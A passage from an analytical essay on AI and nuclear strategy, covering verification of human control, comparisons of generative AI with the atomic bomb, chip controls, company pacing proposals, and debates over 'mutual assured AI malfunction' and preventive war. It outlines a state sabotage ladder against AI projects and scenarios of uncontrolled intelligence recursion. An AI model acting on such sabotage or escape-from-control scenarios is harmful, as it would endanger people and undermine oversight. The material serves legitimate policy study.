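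Rivals would find human control very hard to verify. An inspector can count missile launchers, but can't tell by looking at a command centre whether its officers question what their screens show. Governments won't share the software, and they could change it the day after an inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* accepts that states may have no way to verify human control in each other's systems.

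Kimball proposes keeping AI warning systems disconnected from launch systems, so that a false alarm couldn't trigger a launch directly. Physical separation would be easier to check than good judgement, because an inspector could in principle confirm that no cable connects the systems. However, nuclear powers are unlikely to let foreigners search their command bunkers, and separation wouldn't stop a president from believing a false warning.

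More modest measures don't require inspections. The Arms Control Association suggests independent audits and regular reports on AI in nuclear operations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends that each country periodically review its own systems for ways that an accident or unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, so that a government could quickly tell a rival that a drone's behaviour was an accident.

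A government has good reasons to keep a pledge of human control even if nobody checks, because an accidental launch would be a disaster for it too. That makes the pledge more believable than most unverified promises about weapons. But the incentive is weakest for governments that fear losing their leaders or arsenals in a surprise attack, and Horowitz expects them to be the least willing to sign.

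## Comparing generative AI with the bomb, property by property

Many proposals for controlling military AI borrow from nuclear arms control, on the assumption that the two technologies pose similar problems. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes how common the comparison has become in American policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended racing to acquire advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

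An analogy is good evidence only if the two things share the relevant causes. Drug trials on mice are informative because mice and people process many drugs in similar ways. The bomb made governments cautious because a few weapons could destroy a city within seconds, no defence could stop all of them, and some would survive an enemy attack. If AI has these properties, it should have similar effects, but comparing its developers to Oppenheimer doesn't help establish whether it has them.

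Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI and concluded that the analogy is useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides theories, vocabulary and warnings from failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but anyone who uses it to predict how AI will change relations between states still has to show that the causes are the same in both cases.

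### The claim in its strongest forms

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, said in 2023 that the United States and China might be about to create another tool that could wipe out mankind, Fortune (2023) reported. Later that year, in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) called AI "in some ways even more terrifying" than nuclear weapons and asked whether it might let small groups kill on a scale once possible only for great powers. *Genesis*, a book Kissinger wrote with Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt, treats AI as a force that could upend global power structures, according to Coleman's (2025) review, *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*.

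Chakravorti (2026) argued in Foreign Policy that nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI than electrification or the Industrial Revolution. Both technologies threaten whole systems and require coordination, and the early years of both brought brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions.

The best-known statement is a sentence that hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed in 2023. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, quote it as saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence ranks a danger without claiming that AI works like a bomb, just as its mention of pandemics doesn't imply that a virus works like one.

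Even Kissinger and Allison thought that AI differs from nuclear weapons at least as much as it resembles them. Whether AI is a comparable "paradigm shift" depends on whether the phrase means a new power to destroy, a new logic of deterrence, or a new distribution of power among states. *Artificial Intelligence's Martial Turn* (Zeng 2025) distinguishes the last two. Railways changed which European states were strongest but left them free to use war as a tool of policy, while nuclear weapons made major war between the superpowers irrational.

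The table compares the two technologies on the properties that bear on these meanings.

| Property | Atomic bomb | Generative AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive effect | One weapon can destroy a city | Works through software, weapons or people |
| Speed of effect | Seconds, after a flight of minutes or hours | Hours for a cyberattack, years for economic change |
| Visible demonstration | Test explosions that other states can detect | No event that marks a threshold |
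| Breadth of use | War and threats; related reactors make electricity | Most kinds of office, scientific and military work |
| Builders | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Copying | Years of industrial effort | A download, once someone releases the model |
| Value of being ahead | Very large for the first weapons, disputed after that | Varies with the size of the lead |
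| Defence | Very little against a large attack | Repairs can remove a known weakness |
| Deterrence by possession | Yes, if the weapons can survive an attack | No clear case |

### Destruction, speed and visibility

Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that AI had not yet caused mass deaths, and no known attack using generative AI has since come near the scale of Hiroshima. When armed forces use AI to choose targets, the missiles they fire, rather than the AI, directly cause the deaths.

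The clearest evidence of a new destructive capability comes from software. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, which would be roughly 1,400 of those recorded in 2026.

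AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and a Claude model attacked HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was proposed as an American standard and that experts had examined for two years. In 60 hours and for about $100,000, they found a method that effectively halved the strength of its keys. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key, for example, cuts the work of breaking it by a factor of about 18 billion billion. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day. A similar flaw in a system already in use could let an attacker forge messages until its owners replaced it.

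These discoveries are serious, but the harm from them depends on what people do next. As Gibbons points out, a company doesn't kill anyone by releasing a model. The damage comes later, if users use the model maliciously on a large scale. This may leave time to respond, though it is also harder to say who is responsible or when an attack began.

The bomb was easy to detect. American and British aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive particles after the first Soviet test in 1949, though some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that governments are unlikely to have a comparable way to detect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than human experts at almost everything. They may recognise it only gradually, and at different times.

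Rivals already have this problem with less dramatic advances. In early December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that the two companies had found cryptographic weaknesses and restricted access to the findings. Other governments now know that the weaknesses exist but can't easily tell how much they matter. They may have to act on suspicion, as with hidden missile launchers.

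### Who builds it and how quickly others catch up

Governments built the bomb in secret, while private companies are building AI. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion this year, much of it on AI infrastructure. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two.

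Gibbons compares the heads of these companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. The comparison works as a warning about concentrated power, but a president can keep nuclear weapons locked up, while a company makes money by letting people use its models.

Copying is where the two technologies differ most. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Companies that publish *open-weight* models release the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. Researchers measure how far these models trail the best closed ones by asking how long ago a closed model first reached the same score:

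| Measurement in 2026 | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The first two figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the third from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and the last from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These figures compare released models, so they understate the lead of a company that has not released its best model. Even so, a dangerous capability that appears in a closed model in January may be available to almost anyone by August. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

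Secrecy might slow this down. Before the war, according to an account Hatz cites, the physicist Leo Szilard had limited success in persuading his colleagues to keep quiet about fission. Hatz also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes from the Soviet espionage that key ideas about AI would leak even from laboratories as well guarded as Los Alamos. The issue has come up again in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the work in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

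Being ahead also matters more with AI than with the bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a state either has the bomb or doesn't, and that even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat it. A three-year-old language model has no such effect, because AI's value depends on how well it performs relative to the competition, as with aircraft or engines. This slightly overstates the contrast, since a few bombs that an enemy could destroy on the ground are worth much less than a fleet of nuclear-armed submarines. But an old bomb could still devastate a city, however much a rival's bombs had improved.

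### Defence, and whether AI deters

A defence against nuclear missiles has to work almost every time, and the attacker can add more missiles. Software is easier to defend in one respect, because a patch removes a flaw from every computer that installs it. Software owners can also find flaws with the same AI that attackers use.

But finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws. According to the review, maintainers had fixed 217 flaws and had been told about 4,866 more, so about 4 per cent of the total had been fixed. Defenders may therefore be worse off for a few years even if AI eventually makes software safer.

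Klyman and Piliero list mutual assured destruction among the things that both nuclear weapons and AI can cause. They don't explain how AI would cause it, and the comparison is weakest here. A nuclear-armed state deters attack because its enemy knows roughly what retaliation would do and can't prevent it. A state that threatened to retaliate with AI-found software flaws would have trouble making the threat believable. If it demonstrated the flaws, the enemy would repair them, and if it kept them secret, the enemy might doubt that they existed. The enemy might also repair them by chance before they could be used.

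AI can strengthen a deterrent indirectly, for instance by hiding launchers better or keeping communications open, but the deterrent in those cases is still the nuclear weapons.

### Electricity, railways and nuclear winter

Several critics offer other comparisons. Economists call AI a *general-purpose technology*, which *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) defines as one that has many uses and raises productivity throughout the economy. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. Their benefits came slowly because businesses had to move workers into factories to use steam power and rebuild production lines to use electricity (IMF, 2025).

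The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work the Modern War Institute essay summarises, argues that a state's ability to absorb such a technology often matters more than its ability to invent it. On this view, a country with the second-best models could gain more than the leader if its firms and armed forces made better use of them. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby makes a similar point about the race with China in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026).

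Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect changes in people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Advice on whether to blockade an island is harder to check than a proof or a software flaw.

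The adoption argument is strong for economic growth and for most military uses, because an army has to retrain its officers and rewrite its procedures before AI changes how it fights. It is weaker for attacks, because a few skilled people with a good model can break into a power company without waiting for the rest of society to adapt, and a victim that adapts slowly is easier to attack. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this objection by calling society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

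Railways may be a closer comparison than electricity because their military effect was more direct. Zeng describes how, in 1870, Prussia's nine strategic lines to the front helped it mobilise faster than France, which had four. By 1913 France had 16 and Germany 13. Germany had lost its advantage, and both sides could supply enormous armies in a war that neither could win quickly. If AI follows this pattern, the leader's advantage will be temporary, but wars may become larger or faster.

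*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, compares AI with nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests far from the war. It argues that AI is more likely to do harm through uncertain chains of disruption, such as disinformation and lost trust, than through one sudden blow. The comparison describes indirect harm well but is weaker on causes and prevention. Nuclear winter would follow an unmistakable event, and preventing nuclear war would prevent it. AI's disruptions have many small causes, so no single decision would stop them. CISAC also warns that treating AI as an all-or-nothing danger could repeat the kind of thinking that drove the nuclear arms race.

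Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, classes advanced AI as information technology, which has military effects only through other equipment. Dumbacher notes that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons all led to treaties, while states have agreed only on voluntary restraint and confidence-building measures for cyberattacks and have no agreement on automation. Dumbacher expects agreements on AI to be as limited as those on cyberattacks and automation, because AI's harms are less tangible and its uses more varied than those of the weapons covered by treaties.

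The record supports Dumbacher's forecast, except that states have binding rules on the use of radio frequencies, probably because a country that ignores them also ruins its own broadcasts. Agreement on AI may therefore be easiest where misuse would also hurt the user, as with software that might launch a missile by mistake.

### The Baruch Plan and inspection

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own all dangerous nuclear activities. No country could build its own bombs, and the United States would eventually hand over those it had. Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the plan to the United Nations. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, rejected it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

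Hatz's review gives several reasons for the failure, including growing hostility between the two countries, American secrecy and worries about sovereignty. One study in the review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. This lesson does carry over to AI, because a rival's fear of being locked into second place doesn't depend on uranium. China would have the same reason to reject a freeze on AI that left American companies ahead.

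The same study argues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, estimates that a working treaty came about 25 years after the first bombs. Open-weight models catch up with the leading models in months, so a comparable delay would leave very little to control.

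Kissinger and Allison rejected proposals to abolish or pause AI as repeats of the Baruch Plan, but they wanted an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Inspection is less ambitious than the international ownership proposed in the Baruch Plan, but inspectors still need something they can examine. IAEA staff count and seal nuclear material, install cameras and compare records. The agency aims for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of enough material for a bomb, yet it largely missed a secret Iraqi programme that came to light in 1991.

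Treaty inspectors have also relied on physics. After the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can yet measure an AI model's capabilities in a way that both sides would accept.

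### Can chips play the part of fissile material?

Since inspectors can't measure a model's abilities, many proposals would control the chips that companies use to train it. Chips are physical, expensive and difficult to make. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at more than two-thirds. The American share is much larger. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

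Chips, then, are in some ways easier to control than uranium, which many countries can mine, but harder in others. Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, so a country that makes it arouses suspicion, while the same chips can train a medical model or a hacking one. Chips emit no radiation for a detector to find, and smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Chip controls also come too late to contain a trained model once it is public.

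The amount of computing needed for a given AI result also keeps falling, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb has a physical minimum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Suppose that export controls hold a country to a tenth of the leader's computing power but it keeps up with new algorithms. It could match the leader's present model in about 15 months, the time algorithms would take to become ten times more efficient at that rate. The leader would have a better model by then, but a control meant to deny the country a particular dangerous capability would have failed.

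A fixed legal threshold goes out of date for the same reason. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer, according to the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Chip controls could still be useful. Mauricio Baker, in a study that Hatz reviews, argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods in advance. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres and perhaps check what they are being used for. Such a system could slow a rival or reveal a very large training run, but it couldn't limit powerful AI to nine countries, the number that now have nuclear weapons.

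### AI and the search for secret bomb programmes

AI may also weaken controls on the bomb. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between tools for hiding a weapons programme and tools for detecting one. A language model might replace some of the experts a country needs, and 3D printing might make parts without a conspicuous factory. But AI can also search satellite images and trade records for signs of secret work.

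The model scores detection and hiding. Detection starts at 50 and hiding at 20. Detection improves in two small steps over ten years, while hiding improves continuously up to a ceiling of 120. The chance that some country starts a secret programme is 5 per cent in an average year, and can rise to 20 per cent if hiding gets far enough ahead. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

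| Tools for hiding double in ability every | Ordinary upgrades to detection | Large, early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 76% | 59% |

The result depends mostly on when hiding overtakes detection. With a 36-month doubling time, that happens after about 6.3 years. Over the remaining 3.7 years, a 5 per cent annual risk of an attempt and a 90 per cent chance that it goes unnoticed give an average of 0.17 undetected attempts, or a 16 per cent chance of at least one. The starting scores are guesses, so the percentages are too. Allison and Herzog say the model is meant to organise thinking, not to predict.

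They also assume that AI speeds up hiding continuously but improves detection only in steps, because inspectors have usually obtained new powers and tools only after a scandal such as Iraq's. If inspectors adopted AI as quickly as everyone else, the outlook would be much better. A country would also still need fissile material, which advice from a language model doesn't produce. Under most of their assumptions, money spent on detection does more good early than late.

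### The companies propose limits of their own

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing AI progress. According to *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026), he wanted outside evaluators inside the leading companies, common safety standards among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

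On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

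New START used a simpler measure, the number of warheads. Fewer warheads meant less destruction, and each side could check the other's count. Perplexity is only loosely related to what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could also stay within a perplexity limit while improving its model through other kinds of training. Kaplan nonetheless published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, which is more open than governments usually are at the start of arms control talks.

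A harder problem is that an agreement among American companies would not cover Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka found that this model trails by 93 days, and a six-week pause uses up almost half of that gap. Each company therefore has a reason to keep its pauses short, and the benefit of a short pause may be small. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

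### New destruction, new deterrence or new power?

Generative AI does not yet match the bomb's destructive power. Exploiting the flaws it finds in software and cryptography can do expensive and perhaps lethal damage, but less than a single warhead would do to a city. If a model enabled a small group to make and spread a dangerous virus, however, as many people could die as in a nuclear war. AI Frontiers called it uncertain in 2025 whether such risks were real or hypothetical, and models have become far more capable since.

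The claim is also weak on deterrence. Strategists after 1945 had to explain why a state with a superior army might not dare to use it. AI has produced no comparable puzzle. It changes quantities in the existing theory, such as the chance that an attacker finds a launcher or the minutes available to check an alarm. Those changes could start a war in ways that the theory of crisis stability already describes. Mutual vulnerability would end only if a first strike could destroy every submarine and launcher, and published engineering estimates give little reason to expect that capability within the next decade.

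The case is strongest for the distribution of power. Two countries have most of the computing capacity, a handful of companies decide what to build with it, and states that can't obtain chips or use them well may fall behind in wealth and military strength. That could matter as much as the spread of industry did in the nineteenth century. It would still differ from 1945, when a state's position changed on the day it tested a bomb. A lead in AI has to be renewed every few months and is worth little until armies and firms have learned to use the technology. The main exception would be a lead that sustained itself because the best AI was also the best at building its successor.

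## Arguments about a race for superintelligence between nuclear-armed states

If AI became good enough to build its own successors, a small lead could grow very quickly. Some strategists think this prospect could cause a nuclear crisis before anyone had used the technology to build a weapon. If a government expected a rival to be able to find all of the government's submarines or stop all of its missiles within a few years, it might act while its deterrent still worked. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), stresses that leaders would act on what they believed about the technology. Even if a disarming strike were impossible, the fear that a rival would soon be capable of one could lead to an attack.

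### The logic of preventive war

A state starts a *preventive war* because it expects to be weaker later. Its rival may have no plan to attack, but the rival's growing power is enough of a threat because the rival can't convincingly promise not to use it. In the crises that Schelling modelled, by contrast, leaders fear an attack that may be only hours away.

Suppose a state would lose *L* if its rival became dominant, the chance of this is *d*, and an attack now would have a chance *e* of preventing it. Attacking makes sense if the state would lose less than *e* × *d* × *L* by doing so. If *L* is 100, *d* is 50 per cent and *e* is 60 per cent, the state should accept a loss of up to 30. If an attack would probably only delay the rival, *e* might be 10 per cent, and the acceptable loss would fall to 5.

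Americans argued about preventive war against the Soviet Union while the Soviet arsenal was small or did not yet exist. Von Neumann wanted to attack at once. The philosopher Bertrand Russell mainly wanted to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. The Air Force then suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. NSC-68, a major policy review that year, rejected preventive war, arguing in part that atomic bombing probably would not make Moscow surrender. In 1953 Eisenhower still wondered privately whether the duty to future generations might require starting a war, but his administration's policy soon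 ruled it out.

The United States considered preventive attacks on the Soviet Union and later, before China's first nuclear test, on China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the plans to cripple the Chinese programme as evidence that fear of a rising rival can lead states to consider extreme measures. But the United States attacked neither country. The preventive strikes that states have carried out, such as those on Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran more recently, hit countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

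In the Soviet and Chinese cases, a country that already had the bomb considered how to stop another from getting it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) expect the same pattern with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They think war is unlikely, but that a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI is more likely to start one than a rival trying to prevent that monopoly.

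### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* was written by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI). They most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. A country that controlled the process might be able to dominate the rest, and if nobody controlled it, every country would be in danger. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop it whether or not they expected the country running it to keep control.

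Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). Each state expects its rivals to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance. The threat rises in steps:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power, deleting code |
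| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Several proposed measures are meant to keep a conflict from escalating. Each side would tell the other in advance what it would do and why. Governments would build large data centres far from cities and improve their cyberattack capabilities so that missiles would be a last resort. Inspections would help them distinguish a project in which AI systems develop better AI from an ordinary chatbot service. An AI inspector might examine code on site and report only whether the project complied, to protect secrets.

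The states would also agree not to protect their data centres too well, just as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues think sheltering data centres from attack would be hard anyway. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

MAIM works very differently from mutual assured destruction. A nuclear-armed state whose submarines would survive a first strike can safely wait, because it needs to carry out its threat only after an attack. Under MAIM, a state that waits may lose everything, so it has to act before its rival builds superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM is therefore a standing threat of preventive attack.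 It may discourage a race in the early years, but a government that thought its rival was weeks from success would face the kind of pressure to strike that makes a crisis unstable.

### Red lines, detection and attribution

A nuclear launch is an unmistakable event, but AI improves gradually. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China should decide that American progress has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja set the threshold at a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which a rival could react. Companies also hand research over to AI a little at a time, so there may be no clear moment when they cross the threshold.

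MIRI also warns that a recursion might move too fast for a rival to notice it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the recursion taking months to years, and that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. They argue that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down its power grid. This example is weak because a national blackout would be obvious, and rivals may have had other reasons not to cause one.

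Detecting a rival's progress is harder still, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal underestimates this difficulty. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its software is doing. According to MIRI, even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can grow after training. MIRI also finds the case for inspections circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to admit inspectors, but a state can't make that threat precise until it can see what the rival is doing.

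Hendrycks and Khoja answer that security at most AI companies is poor enough for capable states to spy on them, and that formal inspections could come later. Spying may be enough at first, but it would become less reliable as governments and companies protected their secrets, which a race would encourage them to do.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a victim could tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone identifies the saboteur. That is true, but uncertainty about the attacker makes a crisis more dangerous. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, and *Superintelligence Strategy* counts this as useful cover for an attack. A government whose most important project failed because of a software bug might therefore blame an innocent rival. The American officers of 1980 could check their false alarm against radars and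 satellites, but a government may have no independent way to check whether a failure was sabotage.

Sabotage might also achieve only a delay. MIRI's example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges and probably affected about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In the policy games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but both kept going. Hendrycks and Khoja think a delay of some years would be worthwhile, because states could use it to agree on a more stable arrangement.

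However, even a small risk of escalation can outweigh the benefit of a delay. If *e* is only 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, the largest acceptable expected loss from an attack is 5. A 5 per cent chance that a cyberattack would lead to a war with a loss of 100 would reach that limit. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide not to attack, and the United States might expect this and carry on.

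MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. These are easier to see and to stop, which makes deterrence more workable. But states would have to give up many of the benefits of advanced AI, so governments are less likely to accept this approach.

### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, tries to explain why states might keep racing even if they thought that the result could destroy them all. The paper compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose an attack costs *I*, retaliation would do damage *D*, and *π* is the chance of disarming the opponent. If waiting costs nothing, a first strike is worthwhile only when the prize *V* is greater than

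(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the required prize is 100,000 when the chance of disarming the opponent is 1 per cent, and about 122 when the chance is 90 per cent. Deterrence restrains states because greater damage from retaliation always raises the required prize.

In Tan's AI race, *π* is instead the chance that a new system is safe, and *D* is the damage that an unsafe one does to everybody. The state that waits gets little or none of the prize but suffers the same catastrophe if its rival's system is unsafe, so *D* cancels out when a government compares going first with going second. If the loser gets nothing, going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*.

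For example, if *I* stays at 10 and *D* at 1,000, the prize is 100 and the chance of safety is 50 per cent, then going first gives an expected result of 50 − 500 − 10, or −460. Going second gives −500. The government would therefore deploy a system that it expected to do far more harm than good. It would do so for any prize between 20 and 1,020, a range that Tan calls the *suicide region*. A larger catastrophe makes the range wider.

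A government's belief that it is more careful than its rival makes this worse. If it thought its own system had a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's had 49 per cent, the prize needed to justify going first would fall from 20 to zero. This danger is plausible because several heads of AI companies have justified their work by saying that less careful people would otherwise get there first.

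The result depends heavily on Tan's assumption that if one state waits, its rival will deploy its own system, with the same chance of disaster. If both waited, both would get zero, which is much better than −460. Tan contrasts the paper with a RAND model in which states choose whether to accelerate before a race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan argues that the paper describes a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to continue.

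Nuclear deterrence also fails if each side expects the other to go ahead. Tan's standoff assumes that a state is safe if it waits. If waiting instead carried a 50 per cent chance of suffering the same damage of 1,000, and the chance of disarming the opponent were also 50 per cent, the prize needed to justify a first strike would fall from 1,020 to 20, as in the AI race. So the AI race lacks a deterrent mainly because Tan assumes that the other side will go ahead. This is an extreme form of Schelling's reciprocal fear, and it would weaken if each side had good reason to expect restraint from the other.

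Inspections might provide that reason, but Tan expects them to work only while both sides are far from success. A state that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own. The transparency that MAIM needs could therefore reduce the danger in the early years of a race but increase it in the last weeks.

### Would the winner take everything?

Tan assumes that the first state to get AGI would dominate its rival economically, politically and militarily. The formula is less sensitive to this assumption than the paper's argument suggests. If the loser received 40 per cent of the prize, the prize needed to justify going first would rise only from 20 to 100. The assumption matters more to the case for preventive war, because it makes *L* so large.

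In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would bring such dominance over a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. For the same reason, even enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't let the winner conquer a rival that could still destroy some of the winner's cities.

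A disarming strike would remove that protection, but published engineering estimates suggest that one is unlikely to succeed within the next decade. Fearon adds that a leader could never test such a strike, however clever the system that planned it. A rival facing a perfect missile defence could smuggle small bombs into the country. Fearon also objects to arguments that assume superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, because a sensible policy could not then rule out any threat.

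Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can't base their security on the hope that superintelligence will be manageable. But states also can't start a war over every capability someone can imagine. Fearon's argument is more convincing about what AI could do in the next several years than about what frightened leaders might believe. Fearon accepts that better first-strike capabilities could increase mutual fear in an intense crisis, and recommends making second-strike forces more robust.

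### Is racing in a country's own interest?

Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this view with hypothetical scores. If neither side races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2.

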